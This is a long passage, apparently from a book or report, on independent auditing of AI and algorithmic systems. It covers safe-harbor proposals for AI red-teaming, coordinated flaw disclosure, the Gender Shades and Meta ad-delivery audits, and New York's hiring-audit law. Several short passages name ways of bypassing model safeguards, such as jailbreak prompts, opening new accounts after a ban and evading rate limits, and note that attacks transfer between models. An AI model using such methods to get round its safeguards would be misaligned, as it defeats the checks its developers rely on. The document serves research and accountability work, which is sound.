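Under the legal promise, a company would agree not to sue over good-faith research. It would treat the research as authorized under the CFAA, waive any terms that prohibit it, and make no claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids breaking technical locks on copyrighted works. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the research was done in good faith.

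Under the technical promise, the company would try not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research, offer an appeal when it suspended one, and restore those it had suspended wrongly. It would also open a research access program with independent review, and would not restrict research for being against the company's interests. This promise matters because losing an account can stop a project even if nobody sues, as the Ad Observatory case showed.

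In return, researchers would have to test only the systems the policy covers, avoid disrupting services or violating privacy, and report flaws promptly. They would have to keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If they came across someone's private data, they would have to stop, report it and delete their copies.

Longpre and colleagues reviewed the policies of seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Some promised not to pursue people who reported security flaws, but these promises mostly covered traditional problems such as account break-ins. They seldom covered people who got a model to produce hate speech or bypassed its safeguards. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith. Longpre and colleagues found evidence of an appeals process at only three of the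 companies.

To the group's knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. In the one case the group describes, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was showing that its image generator copied existing work. The artist lost the subscription fee with each ban, and the losses soon reached hundreds of dollars. The evidence of a wider chilling effect is weaker because it comes from informal conversations among researchers. The proposal acknowledges that these conversations left out anyone the rules had deterred altogether.

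An open letter that accompanied the proposal in March 2024 gathered more than 350 signatures, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025). OpenAI had already responded to an early draft by extending its safe harbor to "academic model safety research", but the scope of that extension was unclear. Cohere permitted adversarial testing but made no explicit legal promise. Almost a year after the letter, the Stanford brief found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

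### Whether protection would shelter misuse

Longpre and colleagues argue that someone caught extracting instructions for a weapon could not gain protection just by claiming to be a researcher, because the protection depends on what people did. A person who broke the law, harmed users or ignored the disclosure rules would not qualify, and would have to defend their conduct, in court if necessary. The existing bans discourage honest researchers more than criminals, who have less reason to respect them.

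This is convincing for the legal promise, because a company loses little by giving up the right to sue people who behaved well, but less so for the technical promise. When an account asks for dangerous chemistry, the company has to decide at once whether to block it, and a later review can't undo an answer already given. Longpre and colleagues concede that telling good-faith researchers from malicious users is the hard part. They suggest letting universities or nonprofits approve researchers in advance and give them traceable access, with the approving organization responsible for any misuse. Companies unwilling to share that decision could at least run a transparent appeals process. For the most dangerous requests, advance approval seems the only workable option, although it would exclude some of the independent testers the proposal was meant to help.

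No company can grant immunity from criminal law. In some places it is a crime to generate certain images for any purpose, including testing, and only a government can make an exception.

### What has changed since

The first official answer came from the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024). Section 1201 of the DMCA restricts breaking technical locks, and the Office considers exemptions every three years. Jonathan Weiss had petitioned for an exemption for research on bias in generative AI, and academics and security groups asked for a broader one. Opponents included organizations that license the copy protection on DVDs and Blu-ray discs, which worried that the exemption would extend to any disc player containing AI.

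The Office recommended against the exemption, but its reasoning mostly favored the researchers. It found that terms of service, and companies' enforcement of them, were what restricted the research. An exemption from Section 1201 would not stop a company from closing an account. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, which published an analysis of the ruling, lists three common techniques that the Office does not consider violations of Section 1201:

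- writing prompts that get around a model's safeguards
- opening a new account after a ban
- evading limits on how many requests a user can send

A researcher threatened with a Section 1201 lawsuit over one of these can now cite the ruling. But the Center warns that breaking encryption for research unrelated to security probably remains illegal, and that the CFAA could still apply. The next set of exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) sets December 7, 2026 as the deadline for the first comments on new proposals.

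The Justice Department has said since 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. Its definition covers testing for "a security flaw or vulnerability", which may not include a chatbot that gives worse advice to women. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), a company that runs bug bounty programs, published a framework to fill this gap. Organizations that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, take no legal action against it, grant limited exemptions from their terms and support researchers if others sue them over authorized work.

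The framework resembles the legal promise of 2024, but it is voluntary and covers only systems that the adopting organization owns or controls. For example, a bank could promise to protect people who test its customer-service chatbot, but it could not make that promise on behalf of the company whose model the chatbot runs on. HackerOne lists Anthropic as a customer, but this does not mean that Anthropic has adopted the framework.

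CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (2026) described how the leading developers still set their own rules. OpenAI chose members of its testing network from applicants and assigned their projects, in some cases for as little as five to ten hours a year. Researchers could apply to a separate program on safety and misuse. Under its disclosure policy, Anthropic accepted testing only to find a reportable vulnerability, and asked researchers to do no more than was needed to prove it existed. Anthropic supported their right to publish but wanted to coordinate the timing. One demonstration can establish a security hole, but an audit has to measure how often failures happen, so a rule of minimal proof does not suit it.

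### How a flaw report should travel

A researcher who finds a flaw also has to decide whom to tell. Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that AI researchers had no shared expectations about this. Some did not know whether to warn the company before publishing, and some shared their results only with close contacts.

Software security has an established routine for reporting flaws. Whoever finds a flaw privately tells the company that makes the program, and the company confirms it and writes a patch. The two publish after an agreed time, often with an identifying number from a public catalog so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. If many products share the flaw, a coordinating organization can alert all their makers before anyone publishes. Some algorithm audits have borrowed parts of this routine, including *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit of face-analysis software.

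*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a similar routine for AI, beginning with a standard report form. The finder records which system and version they tested, when, what happened, how to reproduce it, which policy the behavior violates and whom it could harm. If the flaw appears only some of the time, the report should also include statistical evidence. Developers would accept reports about a wide range of flaws, not only security flaws.

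The report would go to the developer and, where others are affected, to a coordination center. The center would pass it on to other developers, to companies that have built products on the model and, where appropriate, to public authorities. Sharing reports matters because models share weaknesses. For example, researchers developed attacks on open models and then used them on GPT-4 and Claude 2. Suppose a tester finds a prompt that defeats five companies' models, tells one company and publishes when that company has fixed it. Anyone who reads the publication could then use the prompt on the other four models. The tester could contact all five companies, but would have to find the right person at each and negotiate five deadlines, whereas a center could set one date for everyone.

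The comparison with software fails when the harm is statistical. A security researcher can often prove a flaw with one working attack and check the patch by trying the attack again. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in 2% of its answers, and the developer says an update has cut the rate to 1%. A tester would need about 2,300 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of confirming such a drop at the usual 5% significance level. The old version may no longer be available, and asking thousands of similar medical questions may get the tester's account suspended.

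A flaw may also have no single patch. A developer can block one harmful prompt, but a tendency to score one group's résumés lower may come from the training data, the instructions or the way an employer uses the scores. Retraining the model to reduce one disparity can increase another, as it would have with COMPAS's error rates. A report can therefore stay open for months while the developer argues that the system has improved enough.

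The case for secrecy is also weaker for discrimination than for security flaws. Security researchers keep quiet at first because criminals could exploit a flaw before it is patched. Few criminals can exploit a hiring program that undervalues women, while the women it rejects could use the information immediately. A 90-day delay makes sense for a prompt that extracts private data, but for discrimination, a short period for the developer to check the auditor's calculations seems enough.

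### Access as a legal right in Europe

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to data from the largest online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. This goes further than a promise not to punish researchers. The law also requires these services to undergo audits, but researchers using Article 40 choose their own questions.

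The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers two routes to platform data. Those who study risks to society, such as threats to elections or to children, can ask for data that is already public on a platform. For internal data, they have to apply to a national regulator for approval as "vetted researchers". They must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can keep the data secure, and make their results public free of charge. If the regulator approves, it orders the platform to provide the data. The platform can ask for changes to the request if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets, but the regulator decides.

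Under these rules, a team like Edelson and McCoy's could ask for ad-targeting data without relying on the platform's goodwill. Their research would have to concern risks in the EU, and they would probably need the second route, because Facebook showed its explanations only to individual users.

The first route, to public data, has worked poorly. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made requesting public data too burdensome for researchers, often leaving them with partial or unreliable results. That December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access. X's terms had forbidden eligible researchers to collect its public data independently, including by scraping. The route to internal data opened only on October 29, 2025, when the detailed rules took effect. The largest platforms' duties under the law had begun more than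 two years earlier.

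## From a published finding to a repaired system

A right to data helps researchers find a fault, but it doesn't make the company repair it. Somebody has to test the product again to learn whether the company did, and auditors seldom do. Researchers did retest the products in two well-known audits. In 2017 two researchers tested face-analysis software, and the companies they named released better versions within months. In 2019 another team examined how Facebook chooses who sees an ad, and the company introduced a repair almost four years later, after a federal lawsuit.

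### Gender Shades

Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, tested three commercial services that guess whether the person in a photograph is a man or a woman. IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii (maker of Face++) sold the services to developers to build into their own apps, so any bias would affect people who had never heard of the supplier.

Researchers normally measured accuracy on collections of photographs that contained mostly lighter-skinned men. In one, only about 5% of the faces were darker-skinned, so a service could fail on all of them and still score 95%. Buolamwini and Gebru assembled a more balanced set of 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. Women made up 44.6% of the set, and darker-skinned people made up 46.4%.

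They then split the faces into four subgroups by skin type and gender. All three services had error rates of at most 0.8% on lighter-skinned men. IBM's service was wrong 34.7% of the time on darker-skinned women, compared with 12.1% on the whole set. The set had about 270 darker-skinned women, enough to place IBM's error rate on similar photographs within about six percentage points of 34.7%, so chance can't explain the gap.

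Before publishing their study, *Gender Shades*, the two researchers followed a version of the coordinated disclosure used in computer security. On December 19, 2017, they sent the paper to all three companies with the company names removed. The companies had about seven weeks to respond before The New York Times reported the results, with the names, on February 9, 2018. When Buolamwini presented the study at a conference later that month, she included results from an updated IBM service. Naming three competitors at once added to the pressure, because a company that did nothing might soon be the only one with a bad score.

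### What happened to the error rates

Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the *Gender Shades* test in August 2018. They used the same photographs and added two services, one from Amazon and one from Kairos, a small company. They published the results in 2019 and revisited them in 2023.

| Service | Named in 2018? | Error on darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Error on darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Error on all faces, May 2017 | Error on all faces, August 2018 |
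|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 9.9% | 1.6% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.2% | 0.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | Not tested | 8.7% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | Not tested | 6.6% |

All three named companies had released new versions, IBM 66 days after receiving the paper and the other two after about 190. Accuracy improved most for darker-skinned women and barely changed for lighter-skinned men, for whom the systems already made hardly any errors. Improving results for one group did not require worsening them for another, so the trade-offs of the COMPAS dispute did not arise.

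The comparison with Amazon and Kairos suggests that naming companies in an audit leads them to improve their systems. In 2018, the error rates of these two unnamed services looked like those of the named companies a year earlier. If all such software had been improving at the same pace, their error rates should have fallen too. IBM and Microsoft also mentioned *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates, which is the most direct evidence that the audit influenced them.

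This still doesn't prove that naming companies made them improve. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so we don't know how fast they were improving. Amazon's error rate on darker-skinned women might have fallen from 50%, for example. There were also only five companies, and the ones named weren't chosen at random. Buolamwini and Gebru picked large suppliers with the right kind of product. Raji and Buolamwini added Amazon because it was promoting its software to police, and Kairos because it had publicly engaged with the original study. Kairos knew about the problem and took it seriously but still had an error rate of 22.5%. That could mean that awareness isn't enough unless a company is named, or just that a small company needed more time.

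The repair may also be narrower than the table suggests. Raji and Buolamwini had not given the companies the photographs, but the 2018 paper explained how to rebuild the set, and IBM built a copy. A company could tune its software to do well on parliamentary portraits without improving much on other faces, so Raji and Buolamwini recommended testing on a separate set. They also left out any face that a service failed to detect, so the error rates don't include detection failures.

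IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its copy of the test, compared with the 17.0% that Raji and Buolamwini measured. IBM had counted only answers that its software gave with more than 99% confidence. Both figures may be accurate, but a developer whose app uses every answer would see an error rate closer to 17.0%.

### Amazon's objections and the case against better face recognition

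Amazon disputed Raji and Buolamwini's results in January 2019. It argued that guessing a person's gender is a different task from matching a face to an identity, which is what police do with the software. It also said they had tested an outdated version, and it repeated the objection about confidence thresholds that it had made to the American Civil Liberties Union. Buolamwini replied that a company whose software is biased on one task involving faces has reason to doubt its other face products too.

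Amazon was right that classifying gender and matching faces are different tasks, but matching turned out to have racial disparities too. Later in 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition algorithms. Amazon had not submitted its software. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as frequent for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. The improvements IBM, Microsoft and Megvii made to their gender classifiers don't guarantee that their face matching improved.

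Some opponents of face recognition object to repairing it at all. If police use the software to track protesters or immigrants, a version that recognizes Black faces more reliably may leave those people worse off. The process of repairing it can also do harm. To make its training data more diverse, IBM built a collection of faces from photographs on Flickr, a photo-sharing site, without the consent of the people in them. Raji and Buolamwini accept much of this criticism. They warn that police and others can abuse accurate software, and that a narrow audit can lead companies to focus on technical fixes for the groups and tasks it measured.

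*Gender Shades* also helped people who wanted to stop the use of face recognition. Civil-rights groups, members of Congress and Amazon shareholders cited it, and San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville were among the cities that restricted or banned government use of the technology. In June 2020, during nationwide protests over racial justice, IBM left the market, Amazon paused police use of its service for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until a federal law regulated the technology. The protests explain the timing better than the two-year-old audit does, but the audit gave campaigners a specific, documented fault to cite.

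### Buying ads to test Facebook

In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) spent more than $8,500 running hundreds of their own ads on Facebook to separate the company's choices from those of its advertisers.

An advertiser on Facebook chooses an audience, such as all adults in North Carolina. Facebook then decides who in that audience sees the ad, partly by predicting who will respond to it. In 2016 ProPublica showed that advertisers could use the first step to exclude people from housing ads by "ethnic affinity". The 2019 study examined the second step. The team ran a set of ads at the same time with the same audience, budget and bidding strategy, so that only the content and the linked website differed. If Facebook ignored the content, every ad should have reached roughly the same mix of people.

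Facebook tells advertisers the gender and region of the people an ad reached, but not their race, so the team used region as a proxy for race. North Carolina's public voter records include race, which let the team upload a list with only white voters from some parts of the state and only Black voters from other parts. If 700 of the 1,000 people who saw an ad were in the second group of regions, about 70% of the audience was Black. For the housing ads, the team also ran each ad with the regions swapped, in case people in Charlotte and Wilmington prefer different houses.

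The job ads produced the largest differences. Ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. Ads for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female, and ads for taxi drivers reached one that was 75% Black. The audience for housing ads ranged from about 51% to more than 72% Black, depending on the property advertised. The audience for a generic ad linking to Google's homepage was near the top of that range. The evidence of skew is therefore the difference between the ads, not each ad's distance from an even split.

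Two further experiments helped identify the cause. In one, the team made photographs 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square but a computer could still read the image. Across the United States, ads with invisible pictures of stereotypically male interest reached a roughly 60% male audience, compared with 45% for those of stereotypically female interest. Users could not have been reacting to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software must have been classifying the images itself. In the other experiment, the team changed only the budget. Ads with the smallest budgets reached more than 55% men and those with the largest fewer than 45%, probably because other advertisers bid more for women's attention. An advertiser with little money could therefore exclude women without intending to.

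Ali and colleagues were careful to call these results "skew". A cosmetics ad that mostly reaches women may be what everyone wants, and their results describe only their own ads, not all job and housing ads. Facebook could also answer that men are more interested in lumber jobs. Later audits addressed that objection, and *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reviews several of them. In 2021 Imana and two co-authors advertised pairs of jobs that required similar qualifications, such as delivering for Domino's, whose drivers were mostly men, and for Instacart, whose drivers were mostly women. Facebook still delivered the ads along the existing gender split, but LinkedIn did not, which suggests that a large platform can avoid the problem.

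### The housing case and the 2022 settlement

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) brought its own case against Facebook a week before MIT Technology Review's *Facebook’s ad-serving algorithm discriminates by gender and race* (2019) reported the study's findings. Facebook had replied that HUD had "no evidence" that its delivery system discriminated. The study supplied public evidence on that point, but it did not lead to the lawsuit, because HUD was already investigating.

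Facebook chose to have a federal court hear the charge, so HUD passed the case to the Justice Department. In June 2022 the department sued Facebook, by then renamed Meta, and settled the same day. According to the department's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms*, this was the department's first case about algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum but a trivial sum for a company of its size. Meta denied wrongdoing (Claims Journal, 2022).

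The more important terms required Meta to stop using Special Ad Audience, a tool that found people who resembled an advertiser's existing customers. Facebook had introduced the tool as a fix after settling with the National Fair Housing Alliance in 2019, but Sapiezynski and colleagues found that the demographic bias persisted. Meta also had to build a system to reduce the skew in how it delivered housing ads. If the government didn't think the system worked, the settlement would end and the lawsuit would continue.

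Meta called the result the Variance Reduction System. For each housing ad, it compares each group's eligible share with its delivered share. The eligible share is the group's share of all the ads Meta showed to the advertiser's chosen audience over the past 30 days. The delivered share is the group's share of the times Meta showed that housing ad.

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible share − delivered share|

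If men and women each have an eligible share of 50% but 40% of the ad's showings go to men and 60% to women, the variance is ½ × (10% + 10%) = 10%. To match the eligible shares, Meta would have to move a tenth of the ad's showings from women to men. Meta takes gender from users' profiles and estimates race from surname and zip code.

When the variance is too high, the system changes how much the ad bids for particular users. Meta's auctions rank ads by a total value:

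total value = bid × estimated chance that the user responds + quality score

Suppose a housing ad bids 10 for a user, Meta estimates a 1% chance of a response, and the quality score is 0.05. The total is 0.15, and the ad loses to a rival at 0.18. If the system raises the bid to 15, the total becomes 0.20 and the user sees the housing ad. It can also lower bids for users in a group that is seeing the ad too often. Advertisers don't learn about these adjustments.

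In January 2023 the Department of Justice announced the targets in *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. By the end of that year, of the housing ads that Meta showed at least 1,000 times, 91.7% had to have a variance of 10% or less by sex, and 81.0% had to meet the same limit by estimated race. Guidehouse, a consulting firm, would check compliance, and the court would oversee the settlement until June 27, 2026.

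### Testing the repair

Imana and colleagues ran the first independent test of the system on real ads. They needed to run the same ad with the system on and off, but Meta requires advertisers to declare housing ads, and that declaration switches the system on. So they used other ads, including ones for golf, a hair product for Black women, two universities and an insurance product, and falsely labeled one copy of each as a housing ad. They ran 36 pairs, half to measure race and half to measure gender, at $20 per ad.

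The system reduced the racial skew. Without it, the variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs. With it, the variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The variance by gender was already below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs without the system.

These numbers are partly circular. Outsiders can't see the eligible shares, so the team estimated them by averaging the ads that ran with the system on, and ads tend to be close to their own average. The test therefore can't confirm that Meta was using the right target. But ads as different as those for golf and for the hair product reached similar audiences, which is hard to explain unless the system was working.

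With the system on, ads also reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12% more. In four of six comparisons for the hair product, both groups saw less of the ad. Philosophers and lawyers call this leveling down, because it makes a distribution more equal without helping anybody. The settlement didn't forbid leveling down, and Meta passed the added cost on to advertisers.

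The settlement measured how often Meta showed an ad, so it also didn't require Meta to reach more people. If Meta shows an apartment ad once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman, it has divided the showings equally between men and women, even though only one woman has seen the ad.

The targets also count every ad equally, however many people see it. Imana and colleagues estimated from data on 32,867 political ads that 79% of all showings would go uncorrected if Meta skipped the largest 19% of ads, as the racial target allows. There is no evidence that Meta does this, but a reviewer who looked only at the percentage of compliant ads would not notice if it did.

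Guidehouse was poorly placed to find such problems. Meta proposed the firm and pays it, with the government's consent. Every four months Meta sends it totals for each ad, and Guidehouse recalculates the variance and compares it with the target. It runs no test ads, has no access to Meta's internal data and receives no cost data. Its recalculation can catch arithmetic errors but not inaccurate totals. The settlement requires Meta to provide any information necessary to verify compliance, so the reviewer's narrow role seems to come mostly from how the parties defined compliance.

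Meta's voluntary promises had less effect. In 2022 a Meta executive said the company planned to use the same method for job and credit ads (The Washington Times, 2022). When the team labeled the hair product ad as a housing ad, 43–44% of its audience was Black. With a job or credit label the figure was 55–60%, not much below the 60–65% with no label. The team tested only one product, three times per label, so this is weak evidence about job ads in general, but it is consistent with Meta having binding targets only for housing.

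To find out whether the extra cost was unavoidable, Imana and colleagues tried a cruder method. They replaced one $20 campaign with four $5 campaigns, for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In most of the 36 comparisons, this reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, which shows that Meta's version of the repair was not the best available. Ordinary advertisers couldn't use this method, because they seldom know their audience's race and Meta doesn't let housing advertisers target by it. Meta could split the campaigns for them, although openly dividing money by race might raise legal objections of its own.

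Upturn's *Minimum Standards and an Evaluation of Meta’s Variance Reduction System* (2025) turned the findings into a guide for legal advocates and enforcement agencies. Court oversight was due to end in June 2026, but anyone with an advertising account, a voter file and about $1,440 could still repeat the main experiment.

### Five ways to get a company to act

Most auditors get less far than either of these teams. *Who Audits the Auditors?* surveyed 152 people in and around the field in 2022, of whom 56 had worked on an audit. Among the auditors, 80% had recommended changes that nobody made, though one rejected suggestion in a long career would be enough to count. More tellingly, 28 of 43 auditors lacked a commitment from the company to fix what they found within a set time. The sample is small and mostly American, and it mixes employees and contractors with outsiders, to whom companies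 have promised nothing.

Of those surveyed, 89% agreed that companies do not act on ethical problems with AI unless they face public pressure. *Gender Shades* is the best evidence for this view. Cathy O'Neil, who runs the audit firm ORCAA, told the researchers who ran the survey that pressure could come from regulators, lawsuits or reputational risk, but "right now, we only have reputational risk. Sometimes." Publicity is fast and cheap, and it requires no legal powers. But it works best on companies that have rivals and care about their reputation, and its effect lasts only as long as public attention does.

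**Lawsuits.** A court can order changes that bad press would not produce. Birhane and colleagues describe how the American Civil Liberties Union won an injunction in Idaho against algorithm-calculated cuts to disabled people's benefits. They also credit Foxglove, a British legal nonprofit, with helping to end an algorithm that sorted visa applications and another that assigned school exam grades. In each case the plaintiffs wanted a government to stop using an algorithm. Meta's case was harder because the system had to keep running in a fairer form. Meta then built the system to satisfy the measure in the settlement, so an error in choosing that measure became a flaw in the product.

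Regulators such as HUD can open an investigation without waiting for a victim to sue, and can demand records that outside auditors never see. Some can also impose large fines, as Britain's data protection regulator did when it fined TikTok £12.7 million for misusing children's data. But a fine punishes past conduct, and somebody still has to check what the company does next. Regulators are also slow. HUD charged Facebook in March 2019, and the new ad delivery system was not ready until almost the end of 2022.

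**Purchasers.** A hospital, employer or police force that buys an algorithm ought to have a powerful threat, since it can refuse to renew the contract. It also holds data that outsiders lack, such as the hospital records that Obermeyer and colleagues used. There is less evidence that purchasers force repairs by themselves, and in the Obermeyer case it was the researchers who worked with the developer on a fix. Cities that banned face recognition took themselves out of the market but did not ask for a better product.

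**Internal staff** can examine a product before it hurts anyone. None of the internal auditors in the survey lacked access to the data or technical details they needed, while about half of the contractors and outsiders did. But internal auditors struggle to get permission to investigate and authority to act. One internal audit lead at a social media company described colleagues' reasoning as "we're going to find a problem, then we're gonna have to fix it". Others said that company lawyers preferred not to know about a bias, because knowing might create legal liability. Staff sometimes overcome this resistance, as at Twitter, which let outsiders examine its image-cropping software in 2021 after users had complained of bias.

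These routes often work together. HireVue, the hiring company that had commissioned an audit from ORCAA, stopped analyzing applicants' faces. But according to Birhane and colleagues, it announced changes only after a privacy group filed a complaint with the Federal Trade Commission.

### Audits that stop at the finding

Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 and found that most concentrated on measurement. Few went on to present demands, organize the people affected or take the results to someone with power over the system. Among studies of particular products, models or algorithms, 32.5% of abstracts mentioned bias and only 14% mentioned accountability. Of all the groups Birhane and colleagues examined, journalists had the most impact, and campaign groups often won changes through the courts.

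The word count is a crude measure, since a researcher can pursue accountability without using the term. The comparison between professions is also somewhat unfair. Birhane and colleagues searched widely for academic papers, but for journalism they looked at ProPublica and The Markup, two of the most prominent newsrooms doing this work. If they had picked the two most influential academic audits, academia would have looked much better. The effects of a paper may also take years to appear, while newsrooms often report the consequences of their own investigations.

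Their practical advice is more convincing, because it fits both of the cases above. An auditor who names a product, identifies a specific fault and says what should change is harder to ignore than one who reports that "commercial systems" show bias. *Gender Shades* did this with three named services and one subgroup. A company may repair only the reported fault, however, so Birhane and colleagues also want auditors to consider the institutions and people around a system. They add that some harms, such as the chilling effect of surveillance, are unsuited to auditing.

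Most people in the field would rather not depend on an auditor's skill at attracting attention. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, respondents ranked a law requiring audits as their top priority among 13 options, and 95% supported one in some form. They disagreed about its scope, with 53% wanting it to cover only high-stakes systems and 42% wanting it to cover all systems. They also split almost evenly on whether the law should define "audit". Liz O'Sullivan, who ran an audit firm called Parity, feared that without a definition, disingenuous companies would rush to sell worthless audits, while O'Neil worried that lawmakers would define audits too narrowly.

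## Audits required by law

In July 2023 New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Most people in the field had asked for this kind of legal duty. But the law, Local Law 144, lets each employer choose and pay its own auditor and, in practice, decide whether its software is covered.

### What New York employers must publish

The law applies to employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. Every year they must hire an independent auditor and post a summary of the audit results on their website. They must also tell candidates that they use the tool. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the employer, but the audit fee evidently doesn't count as one.

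If the tool picks people to move forward, the auditor calculates selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, and then an impact ratio for each group. Many tools give applicants a score instead. For those, the auditor replaces the selection rate with a scoring rate:

scoring rate = people in the group who score above the median of the whole sample ÷ people in the group

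Few employers interview everyone in the top half. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 52 men and 48 women score above the median. The women's impact ratio at the median is 48 ÷ 52 = 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, 14 men and 6 women, the ratio at that cutoff is 6 ÷ 14 = 0.43, which the audit would not show.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so no audit result counts as failing. It doesn't require employers to fix anything, although other discrimination laws still apply, and it doesn't require audits to cover age or disability. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) is the city agency that enforces the law. Its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023) lets auditors omit any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This has a statistical basis, because ratios for tiny groups are mostly noise, but the applicants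 left out are often Native American or Pacific Islander.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human discretion. Under DCWP's rules, an employer meets that test if it does one of the following:

- relies on the tool's output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached in another way

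Two employers can therefore use identical software but have different duties, depending on weights that applicants can't see. The law covers the tool if an employer gives the software's score 40% of the weight and an interview 35%, but not if the employer reverses those weights.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for audits in the autumn of 2023 as a determined job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Among 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both.

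The students found no report for 95% of the employers, but the study can't show how many of these employers broke the law. An employer with no report on its website may not use such a tool, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover it. It may also still be looking for an auditor, have posted the report somewhere the students didn't find, or have paid for an audit and kept it private. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that comply, but they don't know how many the law covers, so the 18 reports could mean that 18 of 20 covered employers complied, or 18 of 300.

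The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used these tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. Most of the employers in the sample hire Cornell graduates. The students didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice sent only to applicants.

The results that employers published looked good, with only 9 of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Yet people in the audit industry told the same research group that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have a financial motive to do this, because the fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case based on a published ratio could cost far more. Wright and colleagues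 can't prove that employers withheld bad results, but their data are what we would expect if employers did.

### What the published audits contain

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every Local Law 144 audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports by 11 auditing firms. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection and some reports had been replaced with newer ones at the same web address.

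In this larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 9 ratios in 386, because it counts audits rather than individual ratios. An audit may report dozens of ratios, and a single one below 0.8 puts it among the 53%.

Three-quarters of the reports used data on real applicants. But employers may pool their data with that of others that use the same software, so readers often couldn't tell how much came from the employer that posted the report. Another 16% used invented or otherwise artificial "test data", which the law permits when there is too little real data. In at least one case, the auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number function, so the audit couldn't reveal anything about the software.

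The most common problem was missing information about applicants. In 83% of audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the auditor left these people out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much that could matter by supposing that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group:

lowest possible selection rate = known people selected ÷ (known applicants + unknown applicants)

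Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.90, and 50 more applicants didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 45 ÷ 150 = 0.30, and the ratio would drop to 0.60. Under this assumption, 70% of the ratios in audits that disclosed the number of unknown applicants could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they instead assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

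One auditor nevertheless declared that tools had "passed", including some that lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

### Weak enforcement in New York

DCWP could have asked employers for the information that applicants can't see, but it mostly waited for complaints. Commissioner Mayuga told the City Council that the agency was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources when the law passed (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The agency had also received few complaints, which is weak evidence of compliance because rejected applicants seldom know that software was involved.

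The New York State Comptroller reviewed DCWP's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective". According to *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached DCWP. DCWP had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits.

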